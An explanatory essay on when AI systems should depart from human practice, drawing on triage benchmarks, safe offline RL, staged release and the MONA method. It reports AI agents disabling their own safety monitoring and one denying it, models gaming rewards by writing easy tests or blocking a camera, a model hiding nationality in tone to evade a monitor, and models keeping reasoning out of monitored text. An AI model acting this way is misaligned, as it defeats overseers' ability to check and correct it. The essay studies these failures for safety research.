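A stricter training rule can help if analysts catch at least a few attacks of each type. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tuned a triage system on alerts from a large company and required it to escalate every training alert that analysts had escalated. On later alerts, the system escalated all those that analysts had escalated in three of four scenarios, and 81 percent of them in the fourth. In the example, this rule would force the model to escalate all 1,000 login alerts, because it can't separate the five labelled attacks from the rest. But if analysts had closed all 50 attacks, the rule would let the model close every login alert. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels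 reflect the company's own tolerance for risk rather than a universal ground truth.

### AI triage tested against known attacks

Researchers who simulate attacks or replay recorded ones know which alerts came from an attack, so they don't have to rely on analysts' verdicts. Even for *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated attacks, experienced engineers disagreed about roughly 8 percent of cases before discussing them.

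In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity and gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts to agents built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model. The agents could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to dismiss an alert. Five common designs each dismissed between 40 and 70 percent of the 225 alerts that came from attacks. They often seemed to treat a search that found nothing as a sign that the alert was harmless. One design dismissed 99 percent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30 percent when at least one search returned something.

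These agents hadn't trained on any centre's verdicts, so avoiding analysts' labels clearly isn't enough to make AI triage safe.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The system needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It dismissed only 3.1 percent of attack alerts and escalated about a dozen harmless ones. However, two types of web-server alert made up 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A rule that escalated just those two types would have missed fewer attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The agents did not have this information, so the experiment is better evidence of how the agents fail than of how well the new system would work elsewhere.

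In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ran a simulation modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. A language model removed 90 percent of the false alarms it received, but it removed 31 to 44 percent of the attacks too. Canale got better results when fixed rules acted first and sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. With Gemini 4 judging the rest, the full system kept 61 percent of attacks at about six false alarms a day. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it, but it dismissed four in three new simulations. The system detected only 17 percent of attacks of the types that Canale had excluded from the tuning.

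Rewarding correct verdicts didn't solve the problem of unfamiliar attacks either. Canale trained a small model this way six times, and each time it became more likely to dismiss alerts from types of attack it hadn't seen. It dismissed between 43 and 86 percent of them, up from 36 percent before training.

Newer models may do much better. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms and also detected attacks well. But the test had only 135 alerts, of which 55 were real attacks. On a day with 24,000 alerts at the supercomputing centre, only two or three would be connected to a successful attack. A system that wrongly escalated 1 percent of the others would add about 240 false alarms, and the test is too small to rule out that error rate.

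This evidence is weaker than the evidence for driving or medicine. Waymo can count injury crashes over hundreds of millions of miles, and the Swedish screening trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women. Yang and colleagues had 11 successful attacks to compare with four years of alerts. None of these tests of AI triage randomly assigned live alerts to an AI or to analysts. Liu and Wang looked for public data for testing an AI's investigations and found that the three closest datasets lacked the hardest cases, in which an attack looks like routine administration or routine administration looks like an attack.

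There is even less research on the other decisions. In Microsoft's dataset, only about 26,000 alerts have a record of how customers responded. Those records show what people did, such as isolating a machine, but not whether the actions were necessary.

### When human speed is unsafe

CyberScoop reports that Verizon's 2026 study of breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations, found a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of the critical flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be exploited, down from 38 percent.

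Attackers are often faster. The median time between the publication of a serious flaw and its appearance in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 in CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026). The 5-day and 43-day medians cover different sets of flaws and start from different moments, so the difference between them isn't a meaningful measure of delay. Still, an organisation that takes 43 days will often be exposed for weeks after attacks have begun.

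An AI that imitates administrators would learn that this delay is normal. A looser constraint would allow some improvement. If people install 5 percent of patches within five days, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise that to at most 50 percent, so at least half would still be late.

Human speed can also become unsafe when attackers get faster and analysts don't. Suppose analysts take four hours to isolate a compromised machine. That is fast enough if an intruder needs a day to reach the next machine, but too slow if AI helps the intruder get there in one hour. A four-hour response is still recorded as a success in the old data, so an AI kept close to the behavior in that data would copy a pace that suited slower attackers.

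Even without AI, some steps in an attack happen too fast for people to stop. In a 2021 intrusion that Yang and colleagues describe, the attacker downloaded files, at least one of them malicious, two minutes after getting into a server. An analyst who needed ten minutes to investigate couldn't have prevented the download. Since 2020 the centre has automatically blocked some suspicious addresses without waiting for a person.

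It is less clear how much AI has already sped up attacks. Exploiting software flaws has become the most common way into an organisation, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Verizon's researchers blame this more on slow patching than on attackers' use of AI, though they expect AI to make the problem worse. Faster patching also has limits. IT Brief New Zealand describes an analysis of 52 actively exploited flaws, half of which attackers had used before public disclosure.

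### The case for waiting

Installing updates quickly can cause serious harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. The update contained new instructions for detecting threats, and it reached even customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the software.

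In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The reporters do describe an indirect link to AI, in which AI tools are finding more flaws, organisations are rushing to patch them before attackers can use them, and the rush can cause glitches.

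These cases support a short delay better than a long one. Waiting helps mainly because a fault may show up on someone else's machines first. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers almost at once, so a staged release that began with a few machines would probably have exposed the fault within the hour. Most of a 43-day wait seems to add little protection. Much of the wait is probably due to backlog, since the median organisation had about 50 percent more critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*.

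An imitator can't easily tell whether people delayed a patch out of caution or because they were behind on their work. If its data contain only installation dates, a patch that an administrator tested for two weeks looks the same as one that nobody got round to for two weeks. Administrators may also have a reason to wait longer than is safe. When a patch causes an outage, people notice immediately and know who installed it, whereas a break-in through an unpatched flaw may come months later or never be discovered.

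Human caution also matters when an AI can weaken the defences themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had switched off or weakened safety monitoring during routine coding work, and ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) notes that one of them then denied it. The other had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and apparently took this to cover safety alerts as well. According to AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

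Most engineers would probably have realised that the instruction didn't cover safety alerts, or would have asked, so a human-likeness constraint might have prevented that case. But OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off, and engineers in a hurry may sometimes do that too. If they do, constraining an agent to act like them could preserve the problem.

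## Choosing deviations that the evidence supports

A KL penalty discourages departures from human practice without regard to how many records support them. Designers can instead let the system depart only where it has enough evidence. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes keeping a system close to well-recorded actions as a common strategy for learning from a fixed set of records. The system's estimate of a rarely recorded action's value is partly a guess, and training can spread the error to its estimates for other decisions.

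### Following people where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, gave this idea a simple form, known as SPIBB. It needs a set of records, the base policy that produced them and a threshold count:

1. Count how often each action appears in each situation.
2. If an action's count is below the threshold, give it exactly its human probability.
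3. Give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
4. Re-estimate the values, since the system's later choices have now changed, and repeat until the policy stays the same.

The table applies SPIBB to the red light and the stop sign with a threshold of 100, assuming that the records correctly rank the safe action first.

| Place | Recorded approaches | Safe action | Unsafe action | Unsafe action after SPIBB |
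|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| Red light | 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 | 0% |
| Stop sign | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 99.9% |
| Stop sign | 200,000 | 200 | 199,800 | 0% |

With only two actions, SPIBB changes nothing until both reach the threshold, which takes about 5,000 approaches at the red light and 100,000 at the stop sign. It therefore corrects occasional errors first. It does not correct a habitual error until enough people have avoided it, which may never happen.

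Even 200 full stops may not be enough. If rolling through injures someone once in a million approaches, the 200,000 records will probably contain no injuries. Full stops will then look slower but no safer, so SPIBB would never choose them.

Laroche and colleagues prove a limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on how much worse the new policy can do than the base policy. The guarantee requires a great deal of data. For one of their tests, a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and scores between 0 and 1, one of the paper's formulas requires about 8 million records of every move in every square to be 95 percent confident of losing no more than 0.1. In practice they used thresholds such as 10 and 20 records and checked the results by experiment.

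On the grid, unrestricted training improved on the base policy on average, but it fairly often produced a terrible policy because one or two lucky outcomes could make a rarely recorded move look excellent. SPIBB almost always matched or beat the base policy, even in the worst 1 percent of runs. In another set of tests, SPIBB was the only method that stayed close to safe when the base policy was very good. When the base policy was very poor, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and unrestricted training did better.

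The paper also tests a variant that can make a rarely recorded action less common than it is among people, but never more common. With 1,000 approaches to the red light, the variant could already avoid running it. At the stop sign, it could only make full stops rarer. The variant has no guarantee, but it was safer than the original in most tests. Laroche and colleagues found that it lost this advantage when the data came from random moves, because the advantage depended on the base policy's tendency to choose better-than-average actions. When people make a habitual error, they tend to choose worse-than-average actions instead.

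### Getting more from the same records

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that a softer version of SPIBB improved both safety and average results. More recent work has tried to reduce the amount of data the method needs or to remove its reliance on the base policy.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools records from situations that share the same unknown probabilities. If a full stop carries the same risks at 50 junctions, ten records from each make 500, well above the threshold. In some tests, pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than a hundred. But one wrong estimate then affects every pooled situation, and the worst runs fell further below the base policy than they did with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold reduced this problem. Pooling also requires knowing in advance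 which situations are alike, and a junction just over the brow of a hill may carry different risks from the others.

Engelen and colleagues can also rule out an action without any data if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another action. This doesn't help at the stop sign, because rolling through can end well and a full stop can end in a rear-end collision.

SPIBB relies on the base policy wherever data are thin, which is safe only if people act safely there. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a *shield* that can ban actions even if people commonly take them. The designer lists the unsafe states, such as a collision, and the algorithm calculates each action's worst-case risk of reaching one, given the data. It bans actions above a risk limit and shares their probability equally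 among the rest. If it banned rolling through the stop sign, the car would always stop.

Scarce data also make the rare action look risky. Suppose the records contain 9,990 rolls and 10 full stops, with no crashes. If we treat the approach as a single decision that ends safely or in a crash, the paper's formula allows for a crash risk of up to about 1.5 percent for rolling and 47 percent for stopping. A 20 percent limit, which three of the paper's four benchmarks use, would ban the full stop and permit the roll.

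### Asking for help

None of these methods can determine from records whether an action that nobody has tried is safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a choice between two unmarked doors, one leading to lasting success and the other to lasting failure. A system can't safely learn which is which by trying them, but it could ask someone who knows.

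Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a *pessimistic imitator*, which asks for help where an ordinary imitator would guess:

1. Keep many models of the person, weighted by how plausible they were at the start and how well they have predicted the person's choices.
2. Select the models with enough weight to take seriously.
3. For each action, use the lowest probability that any selected model gives it.
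4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. Use the remainder as the probability of asking the person what to do.

Suppose one selected model predicts that the person will brake with probability 0.9 and swerve with probability 0.1, while another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3.

As long as the selected models include a correct one, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the person would. The chance that the correct model ever drops out is at most α/w, where w is its starting weight and α sets how readily the imitator discards models. A smaller α is safer but leads to more requests.

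The paper also proves that requests become rarer over time. Specifically, the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all future steps, has a finite expected value. The probability could therefore fall as slowly as one over the square root of the number of decisions so far, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million decisions and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

In a toy example, the imitator took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, covering about 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client quit in 20 runs. The proved limit on the total of the cubes is about 10^50 here, so the theorem is almost useless for predicting the number of requests in practice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also assume that one of the models describes the person exactly, which they admit is often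 unrealistic.

In their 2024 paper on KL limits, Cohen and colleagues prove that a limit measured from the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the person, provided the correct model remains selected. A reward-seeking system therefore can't exploit the imitator's uncertainty the way it could in Theorem 1. This imitator is impractical to run exactly. A collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models could miss the same possibility.

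Plaut and colleagues use a simpler test. Their system finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked a mentor and the mentor took the action the system now plans to take. If that situation is too different from the current one, the system asks the mentor again and does what the mentor does. They assume that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

Under this and some more technical assumptions, the system's average shortfall compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero, even where mistakes are irreversible, and so does the share of decisions that need a request. The number of requests grows roughly as

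T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is the number of decisions and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million decisions need about 32,000 requests if one number is enough, 100,000 if it takes two, and 530,000 if it takes ten. Describing a traffic scene takes far more than ten, so on these figures a car would be asking most of the time.

### When the helper is wrong

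Both guarantees compare the system with the person it asks for help. If that person rolls through stop signs, a car that matches them perfectly will too. Asking also doesn't remove occasional errors, because a person who runs 2 percent of red lights will sometimes tell the car to run one.

Designers can choose better helpers than the people in the records. A majority vote among several helpers would remove most occasional errors, but not a bad habit they all share. A driving examiner who answers as an examiner might correct that habit too.

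Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which a system learns to do better than its mentor. The result assumes that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. In the stop sign example, drivers occasionally make a full stop, but the result applies only if rolling through also counts as safe. The result can therefore help a system improve on a mentor who is safe but inefficient, but not on one whose usual action is dangerous.

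### Deviating only towards caution

A designer might avoid much of this difficulty with a *one-sided* rule that lets the system depart from human practice only to be more careful. It could brake earlier than people do, stop fully where they roll through, or hand control to a person. The rule would allow a full stop no matter how rare it is in the data, but would still forbid driving on the pavement.

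Someone applying the rule has to decide which direction is careful, and this depends on the situation. Suppose a car detects what may be an obstacle, and carrying on would cause a crash half the time if the obstacle is real. On a motorway, where stopping in the lane causes a crash 1 percent of the time, the car should stop only if the chance of a real obstacle is above 2 percent. On a quiet street, where stopping causes a crash 0.01 percent of the time, it should stop if the chance is above 0.02 percent. A rule that always permits stopping could therefore kill people on the motorway, even though it would be fine on the quiet street.

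Pulling over can be dangerous too. In October 2023 a driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually careful after a collision, but the car didn't detect that she was underneath it.

Handing over control is safe only if someone is ready to take it. At motorway speed, a driver who needs five seconds to look up and understand the road will travel 150 metres in that time. Too many requests at once can also overwhelm remote helpers. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars asked remote staff for confirmation at about the same time, and some blocked junctions while they waited. Stopping to ask becomes more dangerous as more cars do it at once, because hundreds of stopped cars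 can hold up an ambulance.

In medicine and security, it may not be obvious which choice is more cautious. Starting vasopressin early exposes more patients to a drug they might not need, while waiting could let shock get worse. Isolating a hacked hospital computer may cut doctors off from patient records. In these cases, a designer needs evidence about both choices before calling either one cautious.

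A system can also be too cautious to be useful. In one of Galesloot and colleagues' tests, a character had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. With little data, the shielded systems avoided the holes but never reached the other side. The guarantee also assumes that every situation offers at least one action within the risk limit. If none does, the algorithm chooses from the actions closest to the limit. A car in the middle of a level crossing may have no safe place to stop, so a one-sided rule has to apply early enough to keep the car from entering until the far side is clear.

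### Collecting the missing evidence

Correcting a habitual error with confidence usually requires evidence that ordinary practice doesn't produce. Simulation is the easiest way to get it, since a simulated car can make a million full stops without hurting anyone. But the simulator's model of the driver behind the car comes from recordings in which hardly anyone came to a full stop. Some work is even harder to simulate. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give the example of a software salesperson writing to clients, whose needs are too varied for any simulation to cover.

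With *silent running*, the AI receives live information and records what it would do while people make the decisions. This costs little and shows how often they disagree. It works well for diagnosis, because the AI's answer doesn't affect whether a patient has cancer. It works less well for actions. If the AI would have stopped the car but the driver kept going, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after a stop.

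Organisations can make silent running more informative by investigating some decisions at random. In the earlier security example, analysts recognised only 5 of the 50 attacks among 1,000 login alerts. Thoroughly investigating 100 randomly chosen alerts would find about five attacks, with a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Checking only the alerts on which the AI and the analysts disagree would miss any mistakes they share.

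Randomised trials can supply the missing outcomes, but their main difficulty outside medicine is that serious harm may be very rare. If full stops cut injuries from one in a million approaches to one in two million, a trial would need about 94 million approaches to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they halved near misses from one in a thousand, about 94,000 would be enough. The smaller trial is far more practical, but relying on it requires evidence that fewer near misses mean fewer injuries.

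### Releasing a change in stages

*Staged release* starts a new policy on a small scale and expands it only if the results are acceptable. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, give a way to choose the size of each step. The designer supplies a policy known to be safe enough, an improved but untested policy, records of harm under the safe one, and the highest average rate of harm they will tolerate. The algorithm then:

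1. Mixes the two policies, using a limit on how far the mixture can favour actions that are rare under the safe policy.
2. Estimates the mixture's rate of harm by giving extra weight to records of actions it would take more often. It also adds one imaginary record with the worst possible outcome, to allow for what the data may have missed.
3. Loosens the limit until the estimate would exceed the tolerated rate.
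4. Releases that mixture, collects new records and repeats the process.

Suppose 10,000 harmless approaches to the stop sign include ten full stops, and the designer tolerates harm in 1 percent of approaches. If the new policy makes a full stop w times as likely, the imaginary record contributes about w/(10,000 + w) to the estimate. So w can be about 100, which lets the car make a full stop in 10 percent of approaches. After another 10,000 harmless approaches, the car has about a thousand more full stops on record, and the same calculation lets it make a full stop 99 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that kept using the original human data would still make full stops in only 1 percent of approaches.

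A tolerance of 1 percent would be far too high for road injuries. With a tolerance of one in a million, the algorithm would need about a million harmless records to approve even the way people already drive. The paper's experiments had much lower stakes. In one, a language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecular design task, and without the method more than 80 percent of its proposals became unusable. Prinster and colleagues found that moderate control gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

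The guarantee covers average harm, with a small allowance for how much the chosen limit depends on any single record. A policy could meet it while becoming more dangerous near schools, so a designer would want separate limits for places where mistakes matter most. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, so a system approved in summer may need new records before it drives on ice.

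A staged release also requires keeping the old policy ready and deciding beforehand which results would mean returning to it. Laroche and colleagues point out that some systems run on many separate devices that can't be updated quickly, and that the outcome of a medical treatment may take years to appear. Each stage has to last long enough for its harms to show. An hour might be enough for an update that crashes computers, but a screening program that misses slow-growing cancers could look excellent for years. Returning to the old policy doesn't undo a fatal car crash, so the first stage should be somewhere mistakes are likely to be minor, such as on slow roads with a safety driver at the wheel.

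## Keeping deviations checkable by people

A staged release protects people only if someone can notice a problem and stop it. The same is true of any deviation from human practice, however good the evidence for it. An *overseeable deviation* is one that a responsible person can foresee, understand, check or reverse in time to prevent harm.

An unusual action can have some of these properties without the others. A car that makes a full stop at every stop sign drives unlike almost everyone else, but anyone who has followed it for a mile can predict the next stop and knows why it will happen. Software that writes a hospital's rota may arrange shifts in a way no manager would have thought of, for reasons nobody can follow, yet a manager can check in a few minutes that every shift has enough nurses. Security software that disconnects a laptop within a second of an alert gives an analyst no time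 to check the decision first, but someone can reconnect the laptop afterwards.

Human-typical actions can also be unpredictable, irreversible, unchecked or hard to explain. Many drivers glance at a phone and drift over the centre line, but the oncoming driver can't foresee it, and nobody can reverse a head-on collision. When an analyst closes two hundred alerts at the end of a shift, colleagues can understand why, but nobody checks the result. A radiologist may struggle to explain why a scan looks normal.

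One property can be enough if it takes effect in time. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, but only after it had crashed millions of machines. The check on a rota can wait a day, but if an action's harm is quick and permanent, someone has to catch the problem before the system acts.

A human-likeness constraint mainly helps people foresee what a system will do. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, objects that the distance a KL penalty measures has no direct connection with how hard an action is to supervise. A full stop may be as rare among human drivers as a swerve onto the pavement, but a supervisor could easily tell them apart.

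### Approval instead of imitation

A designer can train a system to do what people would approve of rather than what they would do themselves. In *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano describes an agent that takes the action it expects an overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length.

Ratings don't depend on how often people take an action. If a driving examiner rates a full stop above a rolling one, the car will stop every time, even if no driver in the records ever did. The overseer can also approve of an action that no person would have come up with, as long as its merits are clear once the system proposes it.

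Christiano points out that no other procedure would get higher ratings, but that this doesn't make the agent optimal. Some actions get low ratings because the overseer didn't see why they would turn out well. And because the agent searches for the highest-rated action, it will tend to find actions that the overseer rates too highly, as happens with any proxy objective. Plain imitation mostly avoids this risk.

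The method in *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", addresses a particular version of that risk, in which a system games its score over several steps. An early step might disable a sensor, for example, so that later steps score better than they should. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the reward it earns now plus all the reward that follows. MONA credits an action only with

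immediate reward + the overseer's approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose a system can begin a task in the usual way, which the overseer expects to be worth 5 points, or with an odd first step that looks worth 3. Following the odd step with a second one brings the final score to 10. Ordinary training passes the 10 points back to the first step, so the system learns the odd plan. MONA gives that step only the 3 points the overseer expects, so the system learns the usual plan. This is a good result if the odd plan scores 10 by disabling a sensor, but it also means the system misses the odd plan when it is a brilliant idea.

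Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to influence anything after its current step, including the approval it will get later. It still has an incentive to make the current step look good.

MONA can also provably improve on imitation. If approval equals the score an expert would go on to earn after each action, a system that optimises perfectly will score at least as well as the expert in every situation. In effect, it chooses the best next action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. The guarantee applies only to the measured score, not to harm that the score leaves out.

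### Three experiments with MONA

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but very easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on independent ones. Both methods used the same grades and differed only in whether the reward for the program was also used to train the test-writing step.

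The second experiment used invented loan applications. The system first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and nationality every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The system with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, but it made better decisions than were possible without knowing nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The rewritten text described these finances as a strength when the applicant was Welsh and as a concern when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the system's performance fell sharply. The MONA system performed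 about as well as is possible without using nationality, and swapping nationalities did not affect its performance.

The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect the model's earlier safety training had trained it to avoid mentioning nationality openly.

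In the third experiment, the system had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the system could block the camera with one box and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) gives the rates from the original team's published data. With ordinary training, the system blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, it blocked the camera in 0 percent and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent.

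That version of MONA had a perfect overseer, which real designers won't have. Heath replaced it with a model trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to gaming. In the best run, the system never gamed the score, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have learned too little to do either. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether an imperfect overseer can prevent gaming in a capable system.

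Farquhar and colleagues found that one change brought gaming back. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and used the resulting score as approval. The system learned to signal nationality to the copy. Approval prevented gaming only when it reflected whether a step seemed like a good idea, not how well the step turned out.

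MONA also does not prevent gaming within a single step. A programmer can cheat in one step by writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge. Approving a car's whole journey at once, for example, would give almost no protection.

### Good actions whose point nobody can see

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts first took for a blunder but recognised as brilliant after the game. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because an overseer wouldn't have approved of it.

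Go has an exact rule for who wins, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the score is imperfect, a strange action may score well because it is a discovery or because the score is wrong, and people may not be able to tell which. MONA is designed to avoid actions that exploit scoring errors, and it misses the discoveries as a result.

MONA can therefore correct a habitual error if the overseer knows that it is an error. It would teach a car to stop at stop signs, but not a medical system to start vasopressin early if the overseeing doctors saw no reason to. Doctors who would overrule the advice would presumably also withhold approval during training. A randomised trial could change their minds. Using one seems compatible with MONA, since the doctors would be learning from an experiment designed by people, and the system would still not be rewarded for the results of its own actions.

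Overseers can let an AI do things they wouldn't do themselves without trusting outcomes completely. In the strictest version of MONA, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, the overseer judges how useful the step will be if the system carries on, so they can approve plans that are easier to judge than to devise. They could also commission a research team or open a prediction market. But traders might foresee that a loan summary with the applicant's nationality hidden in it will score well, and bid up its approval without saying why.

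### Short rules that experts can inspect

If a system departs from usual practice in ways that people can't follow, designers may be able to restate what it does as a short rule. They would look for situations where the system and people act differently, then describe simply what the system does there. In a hospital, the rule might be "start the second drug once the first passes this dose". Doctors can read such a rule, ask which patients it would harm, and test it in a trial.

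*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a pneumonia study that shows why it is useful for people to be able to check what a program has learned. One program learned from patients' records that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using the rule to decide which patients could go home would have endangered those with asthma. Doctors could see the problem as soon as they read the rule. A neural network trained on the same records made more accurate predictions, but the researchers chose not to use it on patients, partly because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

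A short rule usually leaves out some of a system's departures from normal practice. If it reproduces 95 percent of them, the other 5 percent could include the most useful departures or the worst mistakes. If a hospital adopts only the rule and leaves everything else to clinicians, experts will have inspected everything that is new. If it instead runs the original system and treats the rule as an explanation, one in twenty of the system's departures will not have been reviewed by any expert.

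Readable rules can also be wrong in ways that no reader would notice. The asthma rule looked suspicious because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. A rule about an obscure blood test might reflect the same kind of hidden difference in care and still seem plausible. Experts still need evidence about outcomes, but a short rule makes it easier to decide what to test.

### Results that a machine can check

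Some work is too long or too strange to restate briefly, but a machine can check the result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof came from work with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days.

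The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A small program at Lean's core accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

People could therefore rely on the result without following Claude's reasoning or trusting Claude. They had to trust the checking program and read the theorem's statement to make sure it expressed the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. That is far less work than reading the proof. There was also no hurry, since a wrong proof hurts nobody while people are checking it.

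Five days later, a version of only 76,000 lines appeared. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed it. The imaginary reader could read it in about 21 hours. Mathematicians have a better chance of understanding the shorter proof, though it is no more certain than the longer one.

This kind of check is only as reliable as the statement it checks against. In MONA's programming experiment, a machine also checked the result, but the system had written the tests itself and made them easy. Claude couldn't make its task easier in the same way, because mathematicians had fixed the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before.

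Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means to treat a patient well or drive safely. This is partly because people disagree about how much risk or discomfort is worth accepting, and partly because what counts as good treatment or safe driving depends on facts about the world. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from assumptions about how a drug affects blood pressure, but not that those assumptions hold for a particular patient.

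Machines can still check parts of these jobs. Engineers could prove that a pump will never exceed a maximum dose, or that a car's software will always brake when the UN formula for cut-ins requires it. The second proof would assume that the car measures the distance correctly. If its cameras missed the other vehicle, the car could crash even though the proof was correct.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

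When nobody can check the result in time, it helps to know what the system is trying to do. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other models can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended this monitoring, but warned that it misses some cases and that developers might lose the ability to do it as they change how they build models.

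The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

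One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. The hardest problems that GPT-6 Astra solved this way would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A monitor that reads only written reasoning could therefore miss much more thinking than before.

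Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers explicitly tell them to, though they have trouble keeping this up over very long texts. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use, so the results don't show that models usually do it.

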